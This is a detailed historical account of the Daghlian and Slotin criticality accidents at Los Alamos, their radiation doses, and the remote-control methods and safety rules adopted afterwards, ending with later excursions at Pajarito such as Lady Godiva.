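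Estimates of Daghlian's radiation dose changed over decades. Hempelmann and colleagues list a neutron estimate of 96 rad from 1948, which rose to 168 in 1957 and 200 in 1967, after physicists had measured the energies of the neutrons that leak from such assemblies. The gamma estimate rose from 110 rad to 487, then returned to 110. These are averages for the whole body. His hands and arms, which were in the blue glow, received far more, probably between 3,000 and 40,000 rad.

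The 1948 report raises the possibility that Daghlian would have survived if he had left at once. The assembly had been subcritical without the last brick, so pushing that brick off should have stopped the chain reaction. Taking down the rest of the stack only exposed him to more gamma rays. If the gamma dose was 110 rad, leaving would have cut his total to about 400 rem at best, a dose that kills roughly half of untreated people. If the gamma dose was closer to the estimate of 487 rad, staying made a much larger difference.

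Daghlian died on 15 September, 25 days after the accident. McLaughlin and colleagues give 28 days, and Hempelmann and colleagues give 24.

Hemmerly had no symptoms at the time and stayed healthy for nearly three decades. In 1976 doctors diagnosed him with acute myeloid leukaemia, and he died of it in January 1978, aged 62. Radiation can cause the disease, and Hempelmann and colleagues think the accident probably contributed. But his dose was small and one of his brothers had also died of leukaemia, so a family susceptibility may explain at least part of his illness.

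### New rules for the same method

After Daghlian's death, a special committee reviewed all work in which fissile material might become critical. Hayes, in *A Summary of Accidents and Incidents Involving Radiation in Atomic Energy Activities*, a report for the US Atomic Energy Commission, lists the seven rules that resulted:

- Only people on an approved list could do the work, and only people on a second list could lead it.
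- At least two people had to be present besides any guard, and there was also an upper limit.
- The experimenters had to plan the work beforehand, including what to do if something went wrong.
- At least two instruments had to give a clearly audible signal of the neutron level throughout.
- Only one person at a time could change the assembly, slowly and in a way that was easy to reverse.
- No building could contain two assemblies at once that might become critical.
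- Everyone taking part had to agree that the procedure was safe, and any disagreement stopped the work.

Some of these would have changed what happened on 21 August. Daghlian would not have been working alone, and a colleague might have asked why the run couldn't wait until morning. The war was over, so the pressure that had excused so much haste earlier in the year was gone. The plan for a dropped brick might have been to push it off and leave the room.

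Other rules would have made little difference. A second experimenter could not have caught the brick and might well have received a dangerous dose too. Louder counters would not have helped, because Daghlian already knew that adding the brick would make the assembly supercritical.

The rule about reversible changes came closest to addressing the cause of the accident. Read strictly, it would have forbidden holding a heavy piece of reflector above a nearly critical core, because dropping the piece is hard to reverse. The experimenters evidently did not read it that way, since Slotin was lowering part of a reflector onto the same core by hand when he had his fatal accident in May 1946. None of the seven rules required a wall, a safe distance or an automatic shutdown, or limited how much reactivity a single step could add.

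Malenfant gives the laboratory less credit than Hayes does. He mentions only one new procedure after Daghlian's death, the ban on working alone, and finds no evidence that the laboratory had codified its procedures by the time of Slotin's accident. Hayes's version is better supported. A week after Slotin's accident, Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who had been in the room, wrote in a memo that the "existing rules were nominally complied with", and Malenfant himself reprints that memo. Rules clearly existed, whether or not all seven were in force in the form Hayes gives.

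The committee's work also led to serious discussion of remote control as a long-term programme, but people at the laboratory disagreed about whether to pursue it. Hempelmann and colleagues explain that the scientists in charge did not think a reliable mechanism was available and feared that if one failed, it could cause a small nuclear explosion. A careful person beside the assembly could watch the counters and take it apart, and experimenters had done hundreds of such experiments with hardly any exposure.

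This argument had some merit, since a machine that jammed with the core fully reflected would have been worse than a brick that a man could push away. But it assumed that a person would not fail, and Daghlian had just shown otherwise. The record of hundreds of successful experiments was also less reassuring than it sounded. If there were 500 in all, the two fatal accidents amount to one death per 250 experiments, which would be an appalling rate for routine laboratory work. The group also had experience with an alternative to working by hand, because it had already run the Dragon from behind a thick wall.

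Over the following months the laboratory designed and built some remote-control equipment, but experimenters continued to assemble cores by hand until May 1946. Slotin became head of the critical assemblies group in late 1945. He had helped run the October experiment and co-wrote the laboratory's report on Daghlian's accident with two others, so he knew the danger of dropping a piece of reflector as well as almost anyone.

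## Louis Slotin, 21 May 1946

By the spring of 1946, Slotin planned to leave Los Alamos and return to research at the University of Chicago, but he was still needed for Operation Crossroads, that summer's atomic bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* (Zeilig, 2016) quotes a March letter in which Slotin complained of being one of the few "experienced bomb putter-togetherers" left. Alvin Graves, a 34-year-old physicist, was to take over his experiments. On the afternoon of 21 May, Graves asked to see a critical assembly, and Slotin built one around the core that had killed Daghlian.

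### Shells, spacers and a screwdriver

The reflector this time was two hemispherical shells of beryllium, a light metal. The core sat in the lower shell, which was 13 inches across, and a 9-inch shell covered it. About 12 centimetres of beryllium lay below the plutonium and 7 above. Earlier work had shown that this pair of shells could make the core critical. While a gap remained between them, enough neutrons escaped to keep k below 1, and k rose as the gap narrowed.

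Hempelmann and colleagues describe the procedure. Slotin put a small neutron source in place and rested the upper shell on aluminium spacers an inch thick. He held the shell with his left thumb in a hole at the top, removed the spacers and lowered one edge onto the lower shell. Then he slid a screwdriver under the opposite edge. As he worked the blade out, the gap would narrow and the neutron count would rise.

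A spacer sets a minimum gap, so if the experimenter's hand slips, the shell drops onto the spacer and the assembly stays subcritical. To narrow the gap, the experimenter can swap in a thinner spacer and take another reading, which adds a point to a 1/M plot, but each swap takes time. The screwdriver let Slotin vary the gap continuously, but only his grip kept the shells from closing.

Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room, told Zeilig in 1993 that Slotin should have fixed the upper shell in place and raised the lower one towards it, so that any slip would widen the gap between them. One of Frisch's lift machines had worked this way in 1945. Schreiber believed that Slotin knew this and "apparently thought he could get by with the simpler assembly".

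### What the demonstration was for

The 1946 memo that Malenfant reprints is a much fuller account. Schreiber and a colleague named Perlman had come to the laboratory in Pajarito Canyon to check parts for the Bikini tests, including three plutonium cores. They had to wait because Slotin's group was still measuring another core. Someone had left out one of its shells that morning, so the group had to repeat part of the work.

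When Graves asked for a demonstration, Slotin first said that he lacked the materials. Then he remembered the plutonium cores and offered to do one "in about two minutes". Schreiber replied that he would leave if it was going to take two minutes, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. Schreiber explained in the memo that he was joking, because everyone trusted Slotin's ability and judgment.

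The physicists had answered urgent questions with the experiments of 1945, but by May 1946 they knew that these shells could make this core critical. Slotin was giving a demonstration for Graves. *The blue flash* (Wellerstein, 2016) quotes a letter in which Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wrote that the core was getting its "final check" before Bikini, but Schreiber describes those checks as a separate set of neutron and gamma-ray counts that he and Perlman had just finished.

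Teaching Graves was worthwhile because he was about to do such experiments while Slotin was away, and an untrained successor might have been more dangerous than a demonstration. But he could have learned the method from an assembly that could not go critical. With a smaller upper shell, for instance, the count rate would still have risen as the gap narrowed, but the core would have stayed subcritical even with the shells fully closed. Schreiber suggested afterwards that Slotin should have practised the movements first without the plutonium. Using a full-sized reflector added danger but almost no knowledge, so the usual defence of the wartime experiments does not apply to this one.

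The radiation also reached people who had no part in the demonstration. Schreiber and Perlman were busy with their own work. Patrick Cleary, a security guard, was there to watch the plutonium. In a statement that Wellerstein quotes, Cleary said he "did not actually know what the material or sphere was".

### The slip

Eight people were in the room. Slotin stood at a low steel table with Graves behind him and to his right. Kline, Young, Cieslicki and Cleary were at various distances around the table, and Schreiber and Perlman were at a bench about 15 feet away. Schreiber kept working because he expected a slow approach to critical. He meant to turn and watch once the multiplication "got to an interesting point".

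Two or three minutes after Slotin began, a noise or sudden movement made Schreiber look round. The screwdriver had slipped and the upper shell had dropped. Schreiber saw a blue flash around the beryllium, clearly visible in the daylit room, and felt a wave of heat. At the same instant, Slotin flipped the upper shell onto the floor. Schreiber put the time at about three o'clock, although he also said that he and Perlman had finished counting at 3:15. Other records give 3:20.

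McLaughlin and colleagues put the total at 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, less than a third of the number in Daghlian's accident. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory had estimated 1.9 × 10¹⁵ in a 1948 report. Its physicists calculated this from five gamma-ray readings from the hours after the accident, using the rate at which fission products decay. The five results ranged from 4.4 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵, so the average was only a rough guide.

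McLaughlin and colleagues think that Slotin separated the shells in a fraction of a second, perhaps less than half a second, and that the excess reactivity was about 10 cents. As with Daghlian, that figure makes sense only if it means 10 cents above prompt critical, or $1.10 above critical. By the same rough calculation as for Daghlian's assembly, about two thirds of the fissions came in a first spike lasting a few thousandths of a second at most. The spike ended when heat expanded the core, and the remaining fissions continued until Slotin separated the shells.

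The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* includes letters by Philip Morrison, a physicist and friend of Slotin's who worked on the dose calculations. Two weeks after the accident, Morrison wrote that "we are not quite sure what stopped the reaction".

An automatic scram might have saved Daghlian but could not have saved Slotin, since two thirds of his dose would still have killed him. Schreiber wrote in 1946 that the number of neutrons had risen too fast for any safety device he had seen at Los Alamos.

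Slotin's reaction probably saved other people. If he had left the shell in place for several seconds, the assembly might have produced as many fissions as Daghlian's, and everyone who stayed put would have received about three times the dose they actually did. Graves would have received more than 1,000 rem and Kline around 800, both very likely fatal, and Young around 500. Major General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, credited Slotin with saving all seven of his co-workers. Judging by these doses, he more likely saved two or three, since the others were farther away and could have run.

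### Distance and dose

None of the eight was wearing a film badge, although Slotin knew how hard it had been to work out Daghlian's dose. The badges were in a lead box about 100 feet away. After everyone had left the room, Slotin asked for someone to put badges on the assembly. Schreiber went in and did this, then returned several minutes later to take readings and collect two jackets. The badges gave the doctors almost no useful information, because the neutrons had all come in the first flash. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory report describes the errand as a great personal risk and notes that a heavy dose of radiation can leave people unfit to think rationally.

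The best dose estimates therefore come from radioactive sodium in the men's blood. Hankins and Hansen (1968), in *Revised Dose Estimates for the Criticality Excursion at Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory*, combined the old blood measurements with a new calculation of the energies of the escaping neutrons. This raised the estimate of Slotin's neutron dose from the 1948 figure of 386 rad to 1,000 rad. They assumed gamma rays added another tenth.

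Their report identifies the men only by case number, but their ages, jobs and later lives make it possible to match the cases to names. McLaughlin and colleagues list eight total doses without saying whose they were, and the last column below assigns them in order of size. The fourth column shows the dose each man would have received if it had fallen only with the square of the distance, starting from Slotin's dose.

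| | Distance (m) | Neutron dose, Hankins and Hansen (rad) | Neutron dose predicted from distance alone (rad) | Total dose, McLaughlin and colleagues (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotin | 0.4 | 1,000 | – | 2,100 |
| Graves | 1.0 | 166 | 160 | 360 |
| Kline | 1.5 | 77 | 71 | 250 |
| Young | 1.8 | 51 | 49 | 160 |
| Cleary | 2.4 | 20 | 28 | 110 |
| Cieslicki | 2.4 to 4.0 | 8 to 20 | 10 to 28 | 65 |
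| Schreiber | 5.0 | 9 | 6 | 47 |
| Perlman | 5.0 | 7 | 6 | 37 |

Distance from the core explains nearly all the differences in the men's doses. Graves stood just over half a metre farther from the core than Slotin and received a sixth as many neutrons. His total dose of 360 rem was close to the dose that kills half of untreated people, and standing 30 centimetres nearer would have doubled it. The rem figures for the four least exposed men look too high, as Hemmerly's did. Counting each rad of neutrons as two rem fits the figures for Slotin and Graves, but the other four men's figures are about two and a half times what their neutron doses would give with that weighting.

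Slotin's body may have protected some of the others, but the evidence is weak. Hempelmann and colleagues write that he partly shielded Graves, whose head, upper chest and right arm received a higher dose than the rest of his body. The sodium in Graves's blood suggested a lower dose, 116 rad, but Hankins and Hansen attributed this to him standing side-on to the core and corrected the figure to 166. They considered both explanations for Cieslicki. An early sketch placed him behind Slotin, yet he saw the blue glow, so he may have been standing farther back with a clear view. Zeilig describes Slotin as using his body as a shield. His body certainly intercepted some neutrons, but he was standing there to hold the shell.

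At the hospital Slotin told Graves, "I'm sorry I got you into this." He died on 30 May, nine days after the accident, in the room where Daghlian had died. Graves was exhausted for six months, recovered, and died of a heart attack 20 years later at 54. Cieslicki died at 42 of leukaemia, and Hempelmann and colleagues think the radiation probably caused it. They are less sure about its effect on Graves, whose father had also had an early heart attack, and on Young, who died at 83 with severe anaemia. Cleary died in combat in Korea. Schreiber and Perlman were healthy in 1978, and Kline declined to take part in the follow-up.

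### Where the accounts disagree

Cleary remembered the slip differently. In Burt Sauer's retelling, published by the Los Alamos Historical Society, Slotin was prying the shells apart with the screwdriver to take out the spacers. The screwdriver slipped as he was removing one. The lower shell tilted in its cradle, all the spacers fell out, and the shells crashed together.

Hempelmann and colleagues write that the spacers were already out and Slotin was holding the gap open with only the screwdriver. McLaughlin and colleagues likewise write that one edge of the shell was resting on the tip of the screwdriver, and Hankins and Hansen describe the screwdriver as acting as a wedge. Schreiber's memo does not fully match either version. Schreiber, who did not see the slip himself, wrote that Slotin had provided "a safety device in the form of wedges" to catch the shell if it slipped, and that the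 device failed. He may have meant spacers, which would support Cleary, or he may have meant the screwdriver and made it sound safer than it was.

The technical reports are more likely to be right. Cleary did not know what he was looking at, and we have his version only second-hand. It also requires several things to go wrong at once, while the reports' version requires only that a blade slip from under a heavy shell. Slotin looks less reckless in Cleary's version, because he had not yet given up the spacers entirely. In both versions, though, he was removing the only parts that could have stopped the shells from closing, with the plutonium already inside.

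Some smaller errors have spread. Malenfant puts the guard, Cleary, outside the room, although the memo Malenfant reprints lists Cleary among the people around the table. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Death of Louis Slotin* describes the screwdriver as separating the two halves of the core, but it separated the shells around the core.

Nobody could repeat the experiment exactly because, as Malenfant points out, the assembly was extremely sensitive to the position of the spacers and to neutrons reflected from nearby objects, including the experimenter's hands and body. Slotin would therefore have raised k slightly by moving closer to see what he was doing.

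### The warnings

Slotin had been clearly warned of the danger. He had repeated Daghlian's experiment to measure the dose and, according to Zeilig, had spent many hours at Daghlian's bedside.

The best-known warning to Slotin is attributed to Enrico Fermi on weak evidence. In The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin*, Fermi tells him that he would be "dead within a year" if he continued. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) quotes the same words but says the warning was about flouting safety protocols. Zeilig words the remark differently and places it after Daghlian's death. All three accounts appeared decades later, and none cites a witness or a document. Neither Schreiber's memo nor Morrison's letters mention the warning. Fermi may well have said something of the kind, since he was careful about such experiments himself, but people tend to remember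 and sharpen a prediction that comes true.

Slotin had, however, done the screwdriver experiment before without an accident. Popular accounts often say he had done it about a dozen times, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says only "several times". Even a dozen successes would have been very weak evidence that the experiment was safe. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of going wrong, twelve in a row would still succeed 28 percent of the time.

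In a 1996 retrospective written in the style of an official incident bulletin, Malenfant blames the laboratory for the accident. He attributes it to a failure to adopt controls that three earlier accidents had shown to be necessary, and finds management negligent for not recognising the need for effective safety controls and suitable procedures.

Malenfant's conclusion is sound, but the accidents he chose do not support it well. Two of the three are unexpectedly large bursts from the Dragon, which he calls only remotely related. Only the third, Daghlian's, closely resembled Slotin's. Malenfant leaves out the water-tank excursion of June 1945 and Wilson's near miss, both of which would have strengthened his case.

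### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they found the damage more acceptable, until they no longer treated it as a reason to stop. The term describes how repeated success can make departing from the rules seem safe to people, who may not even notice they are doing it.

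Schreiber assumed that Slotin "had done this before and knew how far he could go safely". Morrison called the accident the result of the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment". The committee that met after Daghlian's death had required a plan for every experiment, but Slotin improvised this one when he remembered that the cores were there. The committee had also required everyone taking part to agree that the procedure was safe, so that anyone could stop the work. Schreiber counted that rule as satisfied because the observers had agreed "by their silence".

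Schreiber himself came close to Vaughan's idea. He doubted that new rules alone would prevent more accidents. He recommended that nobody treat a new assembly as something to be "run through before lunch", and that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work move to another job.

Daghlian's death is harder to reconcile with normalization of deviance, which depends on nothing going badly wrong. The same core had killed him nine months earlier during an assembly by hand. Perhaps the physicists blamed that accident on Daghlian for working alone at night and dropping a brick, and several of the new rules dealt with those circumstances. If so, they could believe that they had fixed the problem and still see the many successful experiments as evidence for the method. This is a guess, but it would explain how people who took Daghlian's death seriously could carry on much as before.

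It is also unclear how many people had accepted Slotin's method. In 1993 Schreiber told Zeilig that several colleagues knew about the demonstrations but "were not aware of his unsafe method until it was too late". In 1946 he had written that everyone present except Perlman and Cleary knew enough about critical assemblies to object, and so was equally responsible. Both statements can be true if nobody had watched Slotin closely. The 1946 statement deserves more weight, because Schreiber wrote it within days of the accident and it reflected badly on him. On that evidence, Vaughan's idea describes the group's habits fairly well. It is less certain that it describes the use of the screwdriver, which may have been Slotin's practice alone.

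### One man's temperament

Some people who knew Slotin had a simpler explanation, that he enjoyed taking risks. Karl Morgan, a health physicist who had worked with him at Oak Ridge, told Zeilig that Slotin once wanted to adjust an experiment at the bottom of a reactor's water tank. His colleagues told him to wait until they could shut the reactor down. Over the weekend he stripped to his shorts, dived in and made the adjustment. "He was like a cowboy," Morgan said, "but a good experimental scientist."

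In September 1946 the physicist Robert Brode wrote that there were no automatic safeguards largely because Slotin had insisted they were unnecessary. This is hearsay from visitors, though Brode recorded it within months of the accident. The other evidence that Slotin was reckless is weaker. APS News mentions his boxing, his cowboy boots and his stories about fighting in the Spanish Civil War, but his brother said he had only been on a walking tour of Spain. Bob Stewart, a former assistant, remembered that Slotin insisted on "taking the greatest risk himself", which describes much the same trait more generously.

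Slotin's temperament probably does explain why he used a screwdriver, since spacers were available and a more cautious man would have used them. It cannot explain the rest of the laboratory's record. Slotin was not the one who stacked cubes on Wilson's wooden table, started Daghlian's third run or placed the water tank's two valves 15 feet apart. If Brode's informants were right, Slotin's character mattered so much because he ran the group and the laboratory let him decide what protection the work needed. A more cautious person in his place might have avoided this accident but left the same method in place for the next confident person.

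### The end of hand assembly

Schreiber did not think Slotin had been criminally negligent and hoped nobody would try to establish legal responsibility. He wanted remote control wherever feasible, but he shared the old worry that a machine might fail and cause an explosion. Any machine would need a fast and reliable way to stop the reaction, and he wrote that in this case "Slotin was that safety device."

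Another memo from soon after the accident, quoted by The New Yorker, called for remote controls and for "more liberal use of the inverse-square law", meaning that people should work farther from the core. By the arithmetic in the table, an operator 40 metres away would have received a tenth of a rad of neutrons instead of the 1,000 that Slotin received. With the war over, the laboratory could wait for the equipment. According to Malenfant, the deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until the laboratory had built a facility for doing the work by remote control.

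## Remote control and written rules after 1946

Los Alamos had moved its critical assemblies to Pajarito Canyon in April 1946, a month before Slotin's accident, because the canyon's isolation would protect the rest of the laboratory. After the accident, the laboratory had to protect the experimenters as well. Hugh Paxton, who later led the group there, describes in *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (1983) how the laboratory kept operators far away instead of having them work mechanical hands from behind thick walls. It built simple machines that only moved parts together and apart, rather than robots that copied human dexterity. It relied on gravity to pull assemblies apart because gravity still works when the power fails.

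The first assembly building opened in April 1947. The physicists called it the Kiva, after the Hopi word for a ceremonial chamber, and ran it from an old shack a quarter of a mile away. Los Alamos had added two more kivas by 1960. The first two had ordinary masonry walls that stopped little radiation, but the third had concrete walls 18 inches thick because it stood closer to occupied buildings.

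On a typical machine, the crew loaded part of the material onto a fixed platform and the rest onto a hydraulic lift. Each part was safe to handle by itself. The crew then left, locked the gate and raised the lift from the control room. As on Frisch's lift machines, too high a neutron count triggered a scram, which dropped the lift. By 1951 the operators could watch the machine on television.

This arrangement largely answered the old objection to remote control, which was that a machine might jam and cause a small explosion. A machine could still fail, but nobody would be near it when it did.

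Much of the early work was about storing and carrying weapons safely. In one series of tests, the group stacked weapon cores in a concrete vault with a remotely operated door to find out how many it could safely store together. Paxton (1978), in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site*, recalls that the tests required the country's entire stockpile. The group worked around the clock to shorten the time the cores were exposed, and the army put machine guns on the canyon walls.

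### How far is far enough

The quarter-mile distance had been in use for 15 years when Geer, Koontz and colleagues (1962) examined it in *Hazards Evaluation for the Los Alamos Critical Assembly Facility*. They assumed that "machinery and humans are fallible" and asked what would happen to people at that distance in an extreme accident, in which an assembly ran out of control until it blew itself apart.

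They assumed that an accident would produce at most 10¹⁹ fissions, a thousand times as many as in Daghlian's. Accidental excursions had generally stayed at or below 10¹⁷, and 3 × 10¹⁸ had destroyed the experimental reactor BORAX-I. Two separate worst-case calculations, one for a rocket reactor suddenly flooded with water and one for uranium foils in graphite, had both given 10¹⁹.

Based on radiation measurements from a bare uranium assembly, 10¹⁹ fissions would give a person a quarter of a mile away an estimated 5 rem, the yearly limit for radiation workers in the United States today. Slotin received about 2,100 rem from an excursion more than 3,000 times smaller, because he was standing 40 centimetres from it.

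Gamma rays from the fission products would add about a third of a roentgen, roughly a third of a rem, over the next 15 minutes. Most of that would arrive in the first 100 seconds, before anyone could get far. People therefore had to be at a safe distance before an accident happened, and an elaborate evacuation plan was thought to be of little use.

Distance protects less reliably against airborne material. An excursion that vaporised plutonium could send it drifting towards the control room. The authors dismissed this danger only because they thought a large plutonium excursion was very improbable.

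The figure of 10¹⁹ fissions is not a physical maximum either. In *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility*, Geer, Koontz and colleagues (1969) admitted that the only indisputable limit, the fission of a few percent of all the atoms present, is far too large to be useful, so they argued from experience. Critical facilities had reported 18 accidental prompt-critical bursts in more than 500 assembly-years of work. The largest produced 3.8 × 10¹⁷ fissions, one twenty-sixth of 10¹⁹. They estimated from how burst frequency fell with size that any one assembly had less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of producing a burst of 3 × 10¹⁸ fissions.

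A single additional accident can change an estimate based on 18 events. In September 1968 a reactor at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland had an accidental burst of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ fissions, according to McLaughlin and colleagues. The accident list used in the 1969 analysis did not include this burst, and adding it reduces the margin from 26 to 16. The margin is still large, and according to the 1969 analysis, people inside the control room would receive only about a fifth of the dose outside it.

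None of this helps someone standing next to the assembly, so the laboratory put most of its effort into keeping the area empty. A single key opened the gate and switched on power to the machines, so nobody could use it to open the gate while it was in the control panel. The machines also would not start if the gate was open. Horns and rotating lights warned anyone the crew had overlooked, and a button by the kiva door shut everything down.

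### Five requirements

The laboratory issued its first operating regulations for the site in 1947 and allowed no departures from them. The 1962 report by Geer and colleagues reproduces a revised set, which kept many of the original sentences. Five requirements recur in the revised set.

The first is remote operation. People could add material by hand only if there was clear evidence that the neutron multiplication would not exceed 10, which for a compact metal assembly means about three quarters of the critical mass. A plutonium assembly at that limit is roughly 55 dollars of reactivity below critical, so dropping a brick worth a dollar or two would leave it far below critical. While people were in the room, the precautions had to match those in plants that process uranium and plutonium. The guiding principle in such plants is double contingency, which means that an accident is possible only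 if at least two unlikely, independent failures coincide. Slotin's demonstration would have failed this test because one slip of a screwdriver was enough to cause an accident.

The rules also required slow assembly and close monitoring. At least two neutron counters had to be running, one of them audible, and at least two separate monitors had to be able to trigger a scram. A neutron source had to be present, because without one an assembly can pass critical before a chain reaction starts and reveals it. On machines designed to go critical, the main parts could add no more than 5 cents of reactivity per second near the end of their travel. At that rate, going from critical to prompt critical takes 20 seconds, whereas Slotin's reflector shell fell shut in an instant.

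The crew had to predict the critical point with a 1/M plot, and no step could cut 1/M by more than half. Raising M from 10 to 100 therefore took at least four steps. This limit turned the rule of never adding more than half the predicted remaining mass into a regulation. Any major change in how the material was stacked counted as a new assembly and needed a new plot. *Operating Procedures for the Pajarito Site Critical Assembly Facility* (Malenfant, 1983) adds a pause of at least 30 seconds at each step of a first closure, so that the crew does not read the counters too early.

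Any machine intended to go critical needed two independent ways of shutting down. Both had to work automatically and by hand, and at least one had to remove a dollar of reactivity within a second. Loss of power had to leave the machine in a safe state. Machines that were supposed to stay subcritical needed only one way of shutting down.

The last requirement was a written plan for each experiment. The chair of the group's safety committee, the group leader and the division leader all had to approve it, so nobody could improvise a critical assembly as Slotin had. The crew had to include at least two people, and if any of them was unhappy about safety, work stopped until everyone was satisfied.

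The seven rules that followed Daghlian's death had already called for planning, audible counters and a right to object. The Pajarito rules mainly added numbers and machinery. Under the earlier rules, experimenters had to judge whether a change was slow enough or easy enough to reverse. At Pajarito, a motor limited the speed and an interlock stopped the crew from doing things in the wrong order. The authors still wrote that "regulations alone cannot guarantee safety," and they relied on the vigilance of the people doing the work.

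Over the years the group loosened some rules. By 1969 an approved plan could depart from the general procedures. The group had also stopped assigning a "Safety Man" who took no other part in an experiment, because it thought the role had contributed little. Geer and colleagues argue that responsibility for safety should stay close to the work and that people should not assume someone else is taking care of them. They also preferred simple, convenient precautions to awkward ones, which people are more tempted to skip.

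### From one canyon to a national standard

In 1967 the American Nuclear Society published a code of good practice for critical experiments, now known as ANS-1. The code is only two pages long and leaves each laboratory to set most of the numbers.

| Requirement | What ANS-1 asked for in 1967 | What Los Alamos added |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | Work by hand only within the national standard for handling fissile material; otherwise, remote operation with people protected from an excursion | A limit of M = 10 for work by hand |
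| Slow, monitored assembly | Two neutron instruments, an audible signal, and a safety device that removes reactivity faster than normal operation can add it | A limit of 5 cents a second near critical |
| Prediction | No further step in a first approach until the crew has observed and understood the effects of earlier ones | A 1/M plot, with 1/M at most halved at each step |
| Shutdown | One automatic safety device, which either of two radiation monitors can trigger | A second, independent device for critical operation |
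| Procedures | A plan reviewed by everyone taking part, and a halt if anyone doubts that a step is safe | Written approval at three levels |

The standard is weaker than the Los Alamos rules on shutdown, since it requires two monitors but only one device for them to trigger. It also does not mention a 1/M plot by name. It was meant to cover very different kinds of experiment, and a rule that suits two lumps of metal on a lift may not suit a tank of solution. As a result, a laboratory could comply with ANS-1 and still have less protection than Pajarito did.

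In *Technical Specifications for the Pajarito Site Critical Experiments Facility*, Malenfant and Paxton (1980) link most of the site's equipment rules to numbered items in the 1975 edition of the standard and tighten some of those requirements. For example, power had to start falling within half a second of a scram signal, and the crew had to measure that delay at least once a year.

The laboratory later moved this work to Nevada, where it runs the National Criticality Experiments Research Center. Four machines from Pajarito operate there: Comet, Planet, Flattop and Godiva IV. Comet and Planet are simple lifts of the kind the group used in the early 1950s, and crews still use 1/M plots to approach critical.

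### The scram that caused an excursion

On the evening of 1 February 1951, a crew at Pajarito was measuring how close two pieces of enriched uranium could come under water before they went critical. One was a solid cylinder of 24.4 kilograms and the other a hollow cylinder of 38.5 kilograms. They hung side by side in a tank, and the crew moved them together by remote control, plotting 1/M after each step. With an inch between them, M was 65, and the plot indicated that they would go critical at about 0.6 inches. That estimate was accurate enough, so at 10:20 p.m. the crew pressed the scram button.

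Every neutron counter jammed or went off the scale. The television screen showed steam or smoke near the surface of the water. The assembly had produced about 10¹⁷ fissions, ten times as many as in Daghlian's accident.

Roger Paine, a naval officer in the group, traced the cause in *A Study of an Accidental Radiation Burst* (1951). The scram simultaneously opened a drain, released a sheet of neutron-absorbing cadmium between the cylinders, began to move them apart, and used compressed air to lift the solid cylinder six inches. The lift was the fastest of these actions. The solid cylinder was hanging lower than the hollow one, so it passed directly beside the hollow one as it rose. Paine estimated that this brought their effective centres 0.93 inches closer together. Water rushing past the moving cylinder pushed it sideways by another 0.39 inches. The pair needed to come only about 0.95 inches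 closer to go prompt critical. The cadmium, which might have prevented the excursion, took about 0.7 seconds to fall and arrived after the lift had finished.

The crew had followed the rules. They had drawn the plot, stopped well below the permitted M of 150, and tested the scram several times beforehand. But they had tested it with dummy cylinders of natural uranium, which could show only that the parts moved as intended, not how the movement would change k. The plot didn't show this either, because it predicted the effect of moving the cylinders together horizontally, and the scram moved one of them vertically.

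Anyone standing beside the tank would have received 1,500 to 2,000 roentgens, a lethal dose. In the control room, about 1,200 feet away, the dose was too low for a film badge to register. The highest badge reading, including two weeks of clean-up, was 0.11 roentgens. The group resumed scheduled work in the kiva on the morning of 3 February. Machinists repaired five blistered rings, and the uranium was back in service within three weeks.

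Paine thought the accident could easily have been much worse. If the cadmium wrapped around the solid cylinder had melted, the cylinder alone would have been supercritical in the water, and the excursion might have lasted several seconds. He recommended avoiding sideways scram motions in such experiments and checking fast-moving parts with high-speed film. The 1962 regulations require a scram to lower reactivity continuously, which would have ruled out the scram used in this experiment.

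### Two people, one mistake

The excursion of April 1952 had a simpler cause. A crew was building a cylinder from uranium plates, each about 27 centimetres across and 8 millimetres thick, on a machine called Jemima. With six plates on the lower part, they had brought the two parts together with three and then four plates on top. They then tried five, making 11 in total. McLaughlin and colleagues report that a plot of 1/M against the number of plates clearly shows that 11 was too many. The regulations required a plot, but nobody had drawn one. The crew relied instead on a calculation in which two people had independently made the same error.

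The assembly produced 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions before the automatic scram separated the parts. It did no damage, and nobody received any radiation.

If two people each had a one in 100 chance of getting a sum wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would get it wrong only once in 10,000 times. But people who learned the same method and work from the same figures tend to make the same mistakes, so a second person's check gives less protection than that. Double contingency has the same weakness, because it depends on failures being independent. A graph of the measurements would have been a better check than a second calculation, because it would have made a wrong answer look wrong.

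### Lady Godiva

Lady Godiva was a sphere of 54 kilograms of enriched uranium, named for having no reflector around it. It had three sections, and a scram, or emergency shutdown, pulled the top and bottom away from the middle. From 1953 the group used it to deliberately produce bursts of radiation like those that had killed Daghlian and Slotin. Everyone stayed a quarter of a mile away while the group took the sphere slightly past prompt critical. The sphere produced about 10¹⁶ fissions in a ten-thousandth of a second, until the heat expanded the metal and ended the burst.

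Paxton calls these bursts the "handsomest payoff of remote control". The group had meant only to test its predictions of how metal behaves past prompt critical, but other scientists soon wanted the bursts too. They used them to test electronics that had to survive the radiation from a nuclear explosion, and to study how radiation affects animals, including mice, monkeys and burros. Lady Godiva produced about 1,000 bursts, and two of its excursions went well beyond what the operators intended.

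To prepare for a burst, operators had to find the control-rod settings at which the sphere was just critical. Uranium emits very few neutrons by itself, so they usually assembled the sphere to about 70 cents above critical to get a readable signal in a reasonable time. On 3 February 1954 someone apparently added more reactivity by mistake before a chain reaction had started. The instruments gave no warning because there were no neutrons to count. The sphere reached about 15 cents above prompt critical and produced 5.6 × 10¹⁶ fissions, about six times the usual number. The burst bent or broke several steel supports and slightly warped one piece of uranium.

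McLaughlin and colleagues give the period of this excursion, the time in which power grew by a factor of about 2.7, as 6.4 seconds, but they must mean microseconds. They give 4.7 microseconds for the second accident, which reached 21 cents above prompt critical, and in this range the period is inversely proportional to the excess over prompt critical.
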